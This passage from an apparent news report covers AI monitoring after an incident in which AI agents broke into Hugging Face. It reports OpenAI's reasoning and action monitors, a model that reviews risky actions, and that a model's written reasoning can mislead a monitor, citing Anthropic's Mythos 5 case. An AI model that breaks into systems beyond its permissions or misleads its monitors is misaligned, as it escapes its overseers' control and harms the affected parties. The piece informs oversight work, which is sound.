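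Stopping valid but unwanted requests requires evidence about what the agent is doing, which a token can't provide. OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning and actions more widely. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also tested a separate model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined.

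Both findings come from OpenAI's own tests on an incident it already understood, so the monitoring would probably do worse on a new one. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, as Anthropic found in the Mythos 5 case.
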